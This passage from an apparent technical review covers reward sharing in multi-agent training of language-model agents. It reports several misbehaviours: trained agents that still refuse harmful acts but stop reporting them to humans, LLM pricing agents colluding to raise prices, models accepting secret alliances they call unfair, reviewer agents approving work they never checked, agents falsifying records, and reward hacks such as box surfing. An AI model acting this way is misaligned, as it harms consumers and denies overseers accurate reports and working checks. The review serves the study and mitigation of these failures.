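| Coding (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

On the benchmarks where the organization beat a single agent, one that wrote as much text as the organization recovered about four fifths of the gain, so much of the gain came from writing more. The organization's clearer advantage was speed. Assuming fixed processing speeds, it would take about a third as long as that single agent and just over half as long as the independent agents. Large organizations did worst on coding, where all the agents edit the same files, and in a betting simulation, where they lost 23% of their money while a single agent lost 4%.

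Training probably taught the model to work in this kind of organization. In the same setup, two other models scored lower as organizations than as single agents on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. But Zarov and colleagues did not train either a single agent on the same tasks or an organization with individual rewards, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from collective reward.

### Lead engineers and reviewers

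The organizations also changed how they divided their work. In tasks that involved building software, lead engineers rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. A lead engineer wrote most of the program itself and used 6.5% of its tool calls for coordination, compared with 31% for other specialists. Teammates read its work 15 times as often as one another's. The share of plans that split the program into components for different agents fell from 71% to 36%, while the share in which one agent builds and others test and review rose from 22% to 49%.

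The share of organizations in which an agent reviewed a teammate's work rose from 40% to 67%. Specialists considered or offered help in 10% of teams early in training and nearly 60% later. A collective reward favors this kind of work because a reviewer that finds a serious error gets the same advantage as the agent that fixes it. With purely individual reward, an agent would benefit from reviewing only if the designer rewarded reviewing separately.

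However, the mix of tasks also changed during training, and tasks became longer, which left more time for the benefits of reviewing and reporting to make up for the effort. Similar shifts appeared on benchmarks with a fixed time limit, so the agents had learned general habits. The experiment doesn't show whether collective reward, longer tasks or both caused them to learn these habits.

The agents may have coordinated too much. On long tasks, an organization with eight specialists spent about 30% of its working time on coordination, whereas large teams earned the most when they spent 15% to 20%. A shared advantage corrects this only slowly, because it also reinforces any useless messages in a successful attempt.

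### Refusing to do harm without reporting it

Zarov and colleagues also tested whether the agents would take part in harmful acts and whether they would tell a human. They ran three scenarios 30 times at each of ten points in training. In the first, the agents could take control away from a human committee. In the second, engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report. In the third, modeled on the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on the platform Hugging Face, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack.

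| Scenario | Refusal throughout training | Reporting at update 50 | Lowest reporting | Reporting at update 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from humans | No agent took control | 100% of runs | 7% or less | 7% or less |
| Doctored safety report | At least 99% refused to sign | 68% of engineers | 36% | 53% |
| Cyberattack | No agent joined | 77% of runs | 0% | 0% |

Agents continued to refuse in all three scenarios, but reporting fell sharply and stayed low in two of them. In the safety-report scenario, reporting returned to 68% at update 190 before falling again, so there was no significant overall change. The agents usually still recognized the problem. In the takeover scenario, about 90% or more considered removing human control at every point in training, and none removed it. In the cyberattack scenario, agents considered alerting humans in nearly every run until late in training,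 when they did so in 70% of runs.

The agents may have stopped reporting because training never rewarded them for contacting anyone outside the organization. Zarov and colleagues did not isolate the cause, and collective reward may not be responsible. A single agent trained only to finish tasks also has no reason to contact outsiders, and earlier research found that single agents report wrongdoing less often when their tasks are more complex. Running the same scenarios on an agent trained alone on the same tasks would help show whether collective reward is responsible. The earliest results are from update 50, so they don't show how often the model reported problems before reinforcement learning.

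Collective reward didn't make the agents more cooperative in general either. In a public goods game, their contributions peaked at 81% of what they had, fell to 31% by update 150 and ended at about half. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed above 90%. In a Stag Hunt that required six of eight agents to cooperate, the share that chose the stag fell from 98% to 56%. The agents increasingly cited the safety of a guaranteed payoff to justify their choice, but openly self-interested reasoning didn't become more common.

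In these games, unlike in the training tasks, the agents have separate payoffs. In training, a teammate's success was always an agent's own success, so agents never had to learn when to trust someone whose interests might differ. The results fit the first section's distinction between caring about others and having habits that work within a team.

The agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves was more stable. One scenario had eight crew members and only enough air for six. Through update 190, enough agents left in time in all 270 runs, and fewer died unnecessarily as training went on. At update 200, the crew failed in two of 30 runs. In both, the agents drew lots, most of those drawn declined to go, and the air ran out with six or seven still aboard.

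### Rewards that blend the team's result with the agent's own

Other designers add a separate reward for each agent's own job. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, use

r_i = α·(team reward) + (agent i's own reward)

with α = 1. In one of their teams, a coder writes a program and a tester writes tests for it. The team reward is the share of a set of trusted tests that the program passes. The coder's own reward is the same number, so the blend changes only its scale, which cancels when the coder's attempts are compared. The tester's own reward is the share of its tests that a known correct program passes. That helps it learn to write valid tests, but tests so easy that any program passes them would also earn full reward. Only the team reward gives the tester a reason to write tests that expose mistakes.

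The method also compares attempts differently. At each turn, an agent writes four alternatives from the same starting point, and its advantages come from comparing them. The team then continues with the best one. This gives each agent individual credit, but it scores each alternative immediately. A tester's four sets of tests therefore differ in team reward only if they already affect the program at that point, and a test that helps the coder on the next turn may get no credit for that help.

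Joint training helped greatly in some tasks. On a path-planning problem, Zhao and colleagues found that two agents trained separately and then combined solved 16% of cases, while agents trained together solved 96%. When the jointly trained agents swapped roles, their success fell to 6%, so each had learned a different job. But α stayed at 1 throughout these experiments, so they don't show whether the blend worked better than team reward alone.

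Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, did vary the weight. They trained three agents to judge whether tweets were sexist, each imitating a group of human annotators with different standards. The team's answer was the majority vote, and an agent's reward was

R_i = (1 − α)·(1 if it matches its own group) + α·(1 if the team matches the annotators' majority)

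This resembles the team weight τ, except that the second term is a score for the joint result rather than an average of individual rewards. Accuracy was highest, at 90.3%, when α = 0.17, and Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that a small team weight is best. But accuracy at α = 0 was only 0.4 points lower, a difference of one or two tweets out of 342.

The training rule makes even that difference doubtful. The agents trained only on sampled answers with a reward of at least 0.5. At α = 0, 0.17 and 0.33, an answer reaches 0.5 exactly when it matches the agent's own group. The rule therefore selects the same kind of answers at all three weights, and the results should differ only by chance. The team term affects the selection only at α = 0.5, the highest weight tested.

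The study provides better evidence about a different method, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When the pairs came only from tweets on which the groups disagreed, the agents exaggerated the groups' differences. The strictest group called 22% of tweets sexist and its agent 1.5%, while the most inclusive group called 64% sexist and its agent 95%. Adding pairs from tweets on which all groups agreed largely corrected this. The agents didn't polarize this way when trained on sampled answers with α = 0, so individual reward alone did not cause the exaggeration.

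### Training only the agent in charge

Moonshot, the company that makes Kimi K2.5, avoids dividing credit among the helpers by not training them. One model, the orchestrator, splits a task among up to 100 helpers. Only the orchestrator learns, and Zarov and colleagues report that Moonshot froze the helpers because credit among agents was ambiguous and training them was unstable. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, gives the orchestrator's reward as

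r = r_task + λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish

The second term rewards working in parallel. By itself, it could encourage the orchestrator to start helpers that do nothing useful, so the third term rewards the orchestrator when helpers finish their work. Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that eventually only success at the task counts. OpenAI Five similarly phased out individual reward.

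Training can't make frozen helpers lazy, but it also can't teach them to share information or review one another's work, as the agents in Avalon-M1 learned to do.

### Lazy agents and the length of a conversation

A team can have a lazy member even when its agents take turns and see each other's output. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a pair in which one agent plans and the other carries out the reasoning. Both use the same model and are trained on whether the final answer is correct. During training, the reasoning agent increasingly returned blank replies or summaries of the plan, so the planner solved the problem itself.

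The researchers measured an agent's contribution by hiding one of its messages and checking how much the model's prediction of the next message changed. The reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero during training, and the pair's score on a math benchmark fell slightly, from 75.0 to 74.4. Instructions not to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6 but only partly restored the balance between the two agents' contributions.

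Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to how training averages over turns. Suppose two successful conversations both have an advantage of 1, but one takes two turns and the other six. Each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short conversation and 1/6 in the long one, so training reinforces each reply in the short one more. Conversations with a lazy agent had fewer turns early in training, so the averaging could favor lazy replies.

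The argument is incomplete, because averaging also makes training discourage each turn of a short failure more than each turn of a long one. Zhang and colleagues' opposite claim about failures doesn't follow from their formula. If lazy replies shorten successes and failures equally and don't change the success rate, the two effects cancel. Averaging over turns favors laziness only under further conditions, for example if successes become much shorter while failures stay long.

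To fix this, they stop dividing by the number of turns, add a bonus for messages that influence what follows, and let the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, rewarding it when this makes a correct answer more likely. The influence bonus resembles a difference reward, but it measures a change in the next message rather than in the team's score. A misleading message can also be influential, so the reward for the final answer is still needed to separate good influence from bad.

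| Average over seven math benchmarks | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Original pair | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Pair with the remedy | 58.4 | 62.5 |

With the remedy, both agents' influence grew during training. Restoring the division by turns lowered the score on the hardest large benchmark from 52.3 to 47.9, and removing the influence bonus lowered it to 45.3. Dividing by turns therefore seems to hurt performance in practice, though the theory doesn't fully explain why.

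Jha and colleagues also divide by length, averaging over all the tokens a team writes, and they penalize text as well. Yet their agents learned to share in the sorting task. In that task, a silent agent makes the team fail, whereas a planner can often solve a math problem without its partner. This difference matters because a shared reward is less likely to correct laziness when the team can succeed without the lazy agent.

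### One team reward or separate credit

The results so far favor a single team reward as a starting point. With it, small models learned to share private information and a large one learned to run organizations, without any estimate of each agent's contribution. A team reward also covers work such as reviewing or passing on a number, which a designer might not think to reward separately. In the sorting task, rewarding each agent for its own success removed the incentive to do the work the team depended on.

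Giving every token in an attempt the same advantage makes training noisy, and some of Zarov and colleagues' attempts contain millions of tokens. They needed large batches, which grew from 200 groups of 16 attempts to as many as 900, and they doubt that the method alone would be enough for hundreds of agents. Giving each agent separate credit can make better use of each attempt, as C3 and COSAC did in small teams.

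Some failures that seem to come from using a single team signal have other possible explanations. When Zhao and colleagues applied ordinary GRPO to a coder and a tester, the larger of their two models fell from 17.6% to 10.3% on a set of programming problems, while their own method reached 18.1%. They attribute the drop to comparing messages from different points in different conversations. For Zhang and colleagues' lazy pair, averaging over turns was an additional problem. Neither experiment changed only how credit was divided among the agents.

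The evidence for separate credit comes mostly from teams of two to four agents on short tasks, whereas Avalon-M1 used one advantage for up to nine agents working for hours. A fair test would train the same team on the same tasks with each method, using the same number of attempts. It should include tasks that the team can complete without one of its members, because separate credit can help most on those tasks.

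## Sharing between rivals: collusion

Sharing reward removes an agent's incentive to gain at its teammates' expense. When the agents are competitors, other people often depend on that incentive. For example, customers pay low prices because each seller wants to take business from the other. If the sellers are trained with the same shared reward that makes teammates cooperate, they form a cartel.

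### Two sellers

Suppose two sellers each choose how much to produce, at a cost of 10 per unit, and the market price is 100 minus their total output. If they produce q₁ and q₂, each unit earns 90 − q₁ − q₂. Let each seller's reward be its own profit plus λ times its rival's. Seller 1 then maximizes

(90 − q₁ − q₂)q₁ + λ(90 − q₁ − q₂)q₂

At the best output, a slight increase in q₁ neither raises nor lowers this total, so

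90 − 2q₁ − q₂ − λq₂ = 0

The last term is the harm that extra output does to the rival by lowering the price, which a selfish seller ignores. Seller 2 faces the same condition with the roles reversed, so both produce

q = 90/(3 + λ)

For a pair, λ equals τ/(2 − τ). The table's last column gives the buyers' gain, which is the most they were willing to pay minus what they paid.

| Weight on rival's profit λ | Team weight τ | Output per seller | Price | Profit per seller | Buyers' gain |
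|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 25.7 | 48.6 | 992 | 1,322 |
| 1 | 1 | 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 |

At λ = 1 the price is 55, the same price a monopolist that owned both sellers would charge. Compared with selfish sellers, the pair gains 225 and the buyers lose 787.5. Judged by the sellers' rewards alone, this looks like a solved social dilemma, since each seller earns more than it would by competing.

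Any positive λ raises the price, so even a little sharing does harm. The price rises fastest when λ is near 0; raising λ from 0 to 0.1 adds 1.9, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 1.2.

The price rises even if only one seller values the other's profit. If seller 1 values both profits equally and seller 2 is selfish, seller 1 produces nothing and seller 2 produces 45. The price is again 55, but seller 2 earns the entire profit of 2,025. Seller 1 is in the same position as the sharing agent with a selfish partner in the section on unequal sharing.

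### Common ownership

Economists use the same λ to study common ownership, in which the same investors hold shares in competing companies. Suppose an investor owns half of seller 1 and half of seller 2, and a founder owns the other half of seller 1. If seller 1's managers give equal weight to the two owners' earnings, they maximize half of seller 1's profit plus a quarter of seller 2's. The rival's profit then counts half as much as seller 1's own, so λ = 0.5.

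In general, with the sums running over seller 1's owners,

λ = Σ (control over seller 1 × share of seller 2) / Σ (control over seller 1 × share of seller 1)

If each owner holds the same fraction of both companies, λ is 1, and the theory predicts that the companies will price as if they had merged, even though they are legally separate.

Economists disagree about how much this happens in practice. Managers may be paid for their own company's results, and a diversified investor may never ask them to compete less. A trained agent has no such separation between the owner's interest and the decision. If a company trained pricing agents for several sellers and rewarded each partly for the sellers' combined profit, λ would be part of the reward, and training would favor higher prices even if nobody asked for them.

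### Opposing teams that both gain

Rivals can also find a joint gain when neither is rewarded for the other's results, as long as their rewards are correlated so that some behavior raises both. In self-play, shaped rewards can create this correlation. In Dota 2, for example, both teams can earn a shaped reward for collecting gold, even though only one can win the game.

Suppose two teams can either gather gold in peace or raid each other, with the payoffs of the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma (3 each for peace, 1 each if both raid, and 4 for the raider and 0 for the other if only one raids). A team earns more by raiding in any single encounter, but the teams meet many times in one game, and each could learn to keep the peace as long as the other does. They would then earn plenty of reward while learning little about how to win.

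OpenAI subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's so that the agents wouldn't find such situations. It didn't report that they ever had. Together with the team weight, the subtraction gives hero i a reward of

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τ·(own team's average) − (other team's average)

The five rewards on one team add up to five times the difference between the two teams' averages. The other team's rewards add up to the negative of that number, so all ten sum to zero at any τ. In the example, both teams now get 0 if both stay peaceful or both raid. If only one raids, it gets 4 and the other gets −4. Two peaceful teams therefore no longer do better than two raiding teams, and each team does better by raiding, whatever the other does.

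For the two sellers, this correction corresponds to λ = −1. Each would produce 45, the price would fall to 10, and neither would make a profit. A negative λ thus makes the sellers compete harder than they would if each cared only about its own profit.

The subtraction still allows two opposing heroes to gain together, because only the sum of all ten rewards has to be zero. Suppose one hero from each team leave each other alone, and each collects an extra reward of 1. Each of the two then gains 0.8(1 − τ), and each of the other eight heroes loses 0.2(1 − τ). At τ = 0.3, where OpenAI Five's main run started, each member of the pair gains 0.56. At τ = 1, when rewards are fully shared within each team, the gain is zero. This possibility follows from the formula, but Berner and colleagues don't report any such pairs.

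With three or more sides, two can also gain at the expense of a third while the total stays at zero. The correction doesn't make the rewards measure what the designer wants, either. A team still benefits from exploiting a flaw in the scoring if its opponent doesn't do the same.

Subtracting the enemy team's average reward can also add noise. If all ten heroes' individual rewards fluctuate independently, the subtraction doubles the experience an agent needs under full sharing, because the enemy team's average fluctuates as much as that of the agent's own team.

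### How selfish sellers sustain a high price

Completely separate rewards don't prevent collusion either, if rivals meet repeatedly and can respond to what happened before. Suppose the two sellers from the example are selfish but each produces the cartel output of 22.5, earning 1,012.5 per period. A seller that deviates can earn at most about 1,139 once, by producing 33.75. If its rival responds by returning to the competitive output of 30, each earns 900 per period from then on.

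A seller that stops colluding thus gains 127 in one period and loses 112.5 in each later period of competition, so two periods of punishment are enough to deter a patient seller. Each seller places zero weight on its rival's profit, and the threat of retaliation sustains the collusion instead.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple learning algorithms would discover this. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the long-run profit expected from each action in each situation. Two sellers repeatedly set prices at the same time. Each trained only on its own profit, could communicate only through prices, and started with no knowledge of the market. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, continuing each session until behavior settled.

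The algorithms typically reached prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive level. The competitive level here is the equilibrium price if the sellers met only once. When one seller cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers grew but was still substantial with three or four. It also persisted when the sellers differed from each other and when the market changed randomly.

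The punishments are important evidence because high prices alone don't prove collusion. Calvano and colleagues cite an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak in which algorithms held back output even when they had no memory and so could not punish rivals. Those algorithms had probably failed to learn the most profitable response.

### Does it depend on slow or faulty learning?

Later work suggests that some high prices are a temporary stage in learning. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, show that in a class of pricing games, Q-learning without memory should eventually reach the competitive equilibrium if it explores enough. The time this takes grows extremely fast as the algorithms give more weight to future profit, so high prices can last a long time.

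The updating rule also matters. Ordinary Q-learning revises its estimate only for the price it has just charged, so a bad early estimate of what a price cut would earn can go uncorrected for a long time. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes Banchio and Mantegazza's proof that, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, revising the estimates for all actions at once prevents collusion. A designer might therefore reduce the risk without changing the rewards. These results show that the outcome depends on how the agents learn as well as on their incentives, but they don't explain away the punishments that Calvano and colleagues observed.

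The most practical objection is that the algorithms learn slowly. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that theirs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, although prices started to rise much earlier. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, gives a figure of about a million periods, which would take more than a century at one price change per hour. The algorithm has to try each entry in its table many times, and the baseline table has 3,375 entries, one for each of 15 prices after each of 225 combinations of previous prices.

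Frick used a newer method, soft actor-critic, which replaces the table with neural networks. Learning about one price also changes the algorithm's estimates for similar prices, and the algorithm explores more where it is less certain. Each seller again trained only on its own profit. Some pairs learned to collude within about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years if prices are set hourly.

The faster method was unreliable. In 36% of the tests, punishments made a one-period price change unprofitable. In the rest, a seller could gain by deviating, but usually by only a few hundredths of a percent, which is a weak signal to learn from. Frick kept the simple market of the earlier studies, with constant costs, predictable demand and no new competitors.

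*Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) objects that such simulations let algorithms explore for as long as they need and ignore how this would affect a real company's profits. It also finds that the trained algorithms are easy to fool, so they are risky for any company to use without close supervision.

Some evidence from a real market comes from a study of German gas stations by Assad and colleagues, which Frick summarizes. Average margins rose by almost a third once two nearby competitors had both adopted pricing algorithms, but didn't change significantly where only one had. The rise took about two years, far less time than the early simulations would suggest. The pattern fits collusion better than it fits a general improvement in pricing, but it doesn't show what the stations' software maximized or how it learned.

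### Language models as sellers

A language model doesn't need trial and error in the market because it has already learned about prices from text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers over 300 periods. Each copy saw its own sales and profit, both sellers' past prices, and its own notes from the previous period. Each was told to maximize its own seller's long-run profit, so the rewards were separate, but profit was only a goal stated in the prompt and no training took place.

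The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The second encouraged it to experiment and mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Average prices over the last 50 periods were above the competitive level with both versions. Prices were much higher with the first version, and total profit came close to what a monopolist would earn.

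The agents' notes suggest that avoiding a price war was a reason. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the next price by 0.039 on average, in a market where the monopoly price is about 0.93 above cost. Inserting a sentence about undercutting the competitor instead lowered the price by 0.038. Both replacements also erased the agent's other notes, but their opposite effects show that the content of the inserted sentences mattered.

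This answers the objection about learning time but leaves doubts about realism. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that real companies use different models, private instructions and unequal information, any of which might disrupt collusion. Fish and colleagues report that their results held when the sellers used different kinds of pricing agents, when demand was noisy or unequal, and with the newer GPT-5.2. They acknowledge that their market is simple and that they tested only one length of time. But real agents may also have more ways to coordinate. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which language models that were able to communicate did so to collude.

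### Trying to lower the price

The effect was weaker with another model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93. With the instructions that stressed profitability, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the instructions that mentioned undercutting, the average price was below the competitive price. The profitability instructions therefore still led to higher prices than the undercutting instructions, but the experiment did not replicate the finding that both lead to high prices.

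Garra then tried three remedies. The first was a warning in the prompt that the market was being monitored. The second reduced a seller's profit in proportion to how much it had overcharged so far and how likely a regulator was to notice. The agents saw the lower profit but not the rule behind it. The third added a seller that set random prices around the old competitive level.

The table shows average prices over the last 50 periods. The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The last row uses a lower competitive price, 1.38, because it has an additional seller.

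| Remedy | Price: profitability instructions | Price: undercutting instructions | Index: profitability | Index: undercutting | Runs above competitive price: profitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.57 | −0.17 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 0.24 | −0.04 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 1.43 | 0.08 | −0.09 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | −0.37 | −0.57 | 0 of 7 |

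Garra concludes that changing incentives or adding competitors works better than a warning. That ranking is plausible, but with seven runs per condition, the difference between the warning and the penalty could easily be chance. Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but the new seller also took customers from the other two, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from disrupting their coordination. A regulator would also find it harder to supply a new competitor than to impose a penalty.

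### Offers of a secret alliance

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) gave agents an explicit choice between competing and colluding, which the pricing experiments did not. Four agents played either a bluffing game or a text version of Clean Up. The experimenters offered one agent a private channel to a partner of its choice, or private strategic advice for the two of them, and told it that this was secret and unfair to the other players. The agent could refuse without penalty, and the alliance took effect only if the partner also agreed.

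Each agent had a separate reward based on its own score. These rewards were opposed in the bluffing game but partly correlated in Clean Up, where all the players needed a clean river.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both offers at least 98% of the time, often acknowledging in their explanations that the advantage was unfair. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. But both often accepted the same offers when the description left out the unfairness:

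| Model | Private channel: described as unfair | Private channel: neutral description | Private advice: described as unfair | Private advice: neutral description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |

These two models evidently reacted to the wording rather than to what the alliance would do. They also objected to different things. Qwen2.5-72B always accepted similar help that was openly available to every player, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused that too.

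Acceptance didn't depend much on being told to win. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximize survival and points, all eight open-weight models behaved as before. GPT-4.1 still always accepted the private channel, but its acceptance of private advice fell from 100% to 14%. The scoring rules remained in the prompt, so it still specified what counted as success.

An alliance also requires a willing partner. GPT-4.1 usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner for private advice. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance. An agent that always refuses can therefore block many alliances, as long as the others keep choosing it.

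Zeng and Rudzicz let four small models keep playing after they formed alliances. The allies coordinated against the other players and opened lasting gaps in score. For the larger models, the study measured only whether they accepted the offer of an alliance. Some of them may have treated the offer as a legitimate move in a game, especially one about bluffing, so the acceptance rates are weaker evidence of how the models would behave in a real market or workplace.

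### Reviewers who stop checking

Agents that are supposed to check each other can also drift into collusion. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang introduced earlier that year. In each of ten episodes, two agents complete separate tasks and then review each other's work. The rule is to reject the work unless they have received its complete log. But the agents can exchange only about 1,000 characters, and logs are usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, so following the rule means always rejecting.

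The reward in the game is fully shared. Both agents get 10 points for each of the two verdicts that matches whether the work was correct. Since the work is correct 87% of the time, accepting it unseen earns 8.7 points per verdict on average, and rejecting it earns 1.3. After each episode the agents learn their score and write a private note to themselves. They start out rejecting, repeatedly learn that they were wrong, and persuade themselves to relax the rule. Shi and colleagues found that this happened in 93.6% of runs across ten models.

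Agents gain by accepting unseen work because their verdicts are scored on whether the work turned out to be correct, rather than on whether they checked it. Lowering the team weight would not help. Even if each agent received points only for its own verdict, accepting unseen work would earn it 8.7 points and rejecting it 1.3. The two agents don't need to agree to do this, because each does better by accepting, regardless of what the other does.

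Nor would a fixed penalty for accepting faulty work. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1. Luo and colleagues calculate that if the work is correct with probability p, the extra penalty has to exceed

(4p − 2)/(1 − p)

This is about 11 at p = 0.87 and 36 at p = 0.95, so the penalty has to grow as the agents become more competent.

### Training against collusion

Luo and colleagues instead changed the reward used in training, while the agents still saw the original score. If the complete log has arrived, a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. If it hasn't, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns −1, whether or not the work is correct.

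This training mostly rewards each agent separately. Each verdict earns only its own reward, and each private note earns the reward of the same agent's next verdict. An agent's work on its own task earns 1 if its answer is correct and −1 if not. Messages instead earn the average of both agents' verdict rewards, because a message affects what both agents can check.

The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 192 interactions of six episodes each, some of which allowed the log to get through. They then tested it on ten new sequences of ten episodes. The first two rows of the table cover only the version in which the log can't get through.

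| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accepted without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Single verdicts that accepted without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Faulty work rejected | 25.0% | 70.4% |
| Work accepted when the log had arrived | 92.0% | 92.3% |
| Agents' own tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |

The agents still accepted work as readily as before once they had the log, so they had not learned to reject everything. When paired with an untrained partner, they accepted work without the log in only 8.5% of verdicts. After four rounds of training, agents that were not rewarded for their own tasks solved 80.8% of them, compared with 86.7% under the full method, and colluded three times as often.

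Trained agents were still told that most of their rejections were wrong, but in the next episode they accepted work without checking the log only 4% of the time, compared with 58% before training. The pressure to collude was still there, which makes this result more convincing than one achieved by changing the game. Removing the pressure may not be enough once the habit has formed. Luo and colleagues cite Cahyono (2026), in which colluding agents kept accepting unchecked work even after the incentive was gone and they had new partners.

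The evidence covers one model and one rule. The method also needs a mechanical way to tell whether the evidence arrived, such as comparing the messages with the log, so it doesn't extend to rules that take judgment to apply. The agents must not be able to tamper with that check. Luo and colleagues note that agents falsified parts of their own records during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

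## Exploiting flaws in the environment

Approving unseen work to earn points is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring or the environment to earn reward against the designer's intent. The team weight τ can affect which exploits earn reward and which agents benefit, but no value of τ corrects the score.

### Riding boxes in hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a simulated 3D world with movable boxes and ramps. A game lasts 240 steps, and for the first 40% the seekers can't move and nobody gets any reward. After that, every hider gets 1 at each step if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place but get no reward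 for doing so, and an agent that goes too far outside the play area gets −10.

Self-play produced six strategies in turn:

| Games played so far | Team | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Use a ramp to jump into the shelter |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
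| About 380 million | Seekers | Ride a box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders | Lock every box before building |

Riding a box, which Baker and colleagues call box surfing, depends on a flaw in the simulation. An agent can push itself along without touching the ground, and a box it is holding moves with it. A seeker brings a box to one of the locked ramps, climbs onto the box, grabs it and rides it to the hiders' shelter. Baker and colleagues had expected the ramp defense to be the last stage.

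Baker and colleagues left box surfing in the game, and the hiders learned to prevent it themselves. Some hiders also fled the environment while shielding themselves with boxes, and some agents exploited inaccuracies in the physics. A penalty for leaving the play area discouraged running away, and in a simpler version of the game the researchers also penalized agents for taking objects outside. They left the general problem of building environments without such flaws to future research.

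Baker and colleagues did not compare team reward with individual reward, so these exploits can't be attributed to shared reward. Games with one hider and one seeker, where team reward and individual reward are the same, also went through all six stages as long as the rooms and object positions varied, so box surfing evidently doesn't require shared reward.

Changing τ would have made no difference in the larger teams either, because all the hiders get the same reward. Comparing values of τ would require a different reward, such as one based only on each hider's own success at staying hidden. A hider could then take the last safe place and leave a teammate outside without losing reward. Under the actual rule, an exposed teammate lowers every hider's reward.

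Hiders shared a joint score, which gave them a reason to divide the work. They often brought separate boxes to the building site. During the preparation period, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more.

### Trapping the seekers

In a variant of the game, three hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from two seekers. Whenever a seeker collected a piece, each seeker received a reward of 3 and each hider a reward of -3. Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food, but teamwork led to unexpected behavior.

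The hiders instead used the preparation period to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The rules allowed this, but it defeated the purpose of the task. Two hiders did the pushing while the third followed at a distance. Once the pushers had finished, the third quickly brought a box to close the trap without blocking their way out.

The hiders also received a penalty of −1 for being too close to the outer walls after the preparation period. When Baker and colleagues removed the penalty, the same trap appeared after half as much training, and one hider stayed inside with the seekers. When they extended the penalty to the whole game, the hiders learned to stay near the center and push the seekers away with a long box, which took twice as much training as the original version. The penalty affected how the hiders set the trap and how soon they discovered it, but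 they set it in every version. Fixing the seekers in place during the preparation period would probably have prevented the trap.

Another variant shows how a designer can add a reward without distracting agents from the main task. When any hider ate food, all the hiders shared an extra reward equally, but only if all of them were hidden at the time. Chasing food in the open therefore earned nothing. The hiders built their fort around the food and ate it there.

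### When one agent can farm a reward

Shaped rewards are easier to exploit than a single score for the final result, because an agent can often collect them without making progress. Suppose two robots deliver packages, and a flaw lets a robot earn a reward of 3 by repeatedly picking up and putting down the same package. In the same time, it could do work that earns each robot a joint reward of 2.

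At τ = 0, farming earns the robot 3 and working earns it 2, so it farms. At τ = 1, it keeps half of the farmed reward, or 1.5, but still gets 2 for working. Working earns more when τ is above 2/3. Sharing helps because it divides individual rewards without reducing joint ones, as it did with gold and towers, respectively, in OpenAI Five. If working earned only individual reward, τ would scale both options equally and the robot would keep farming.

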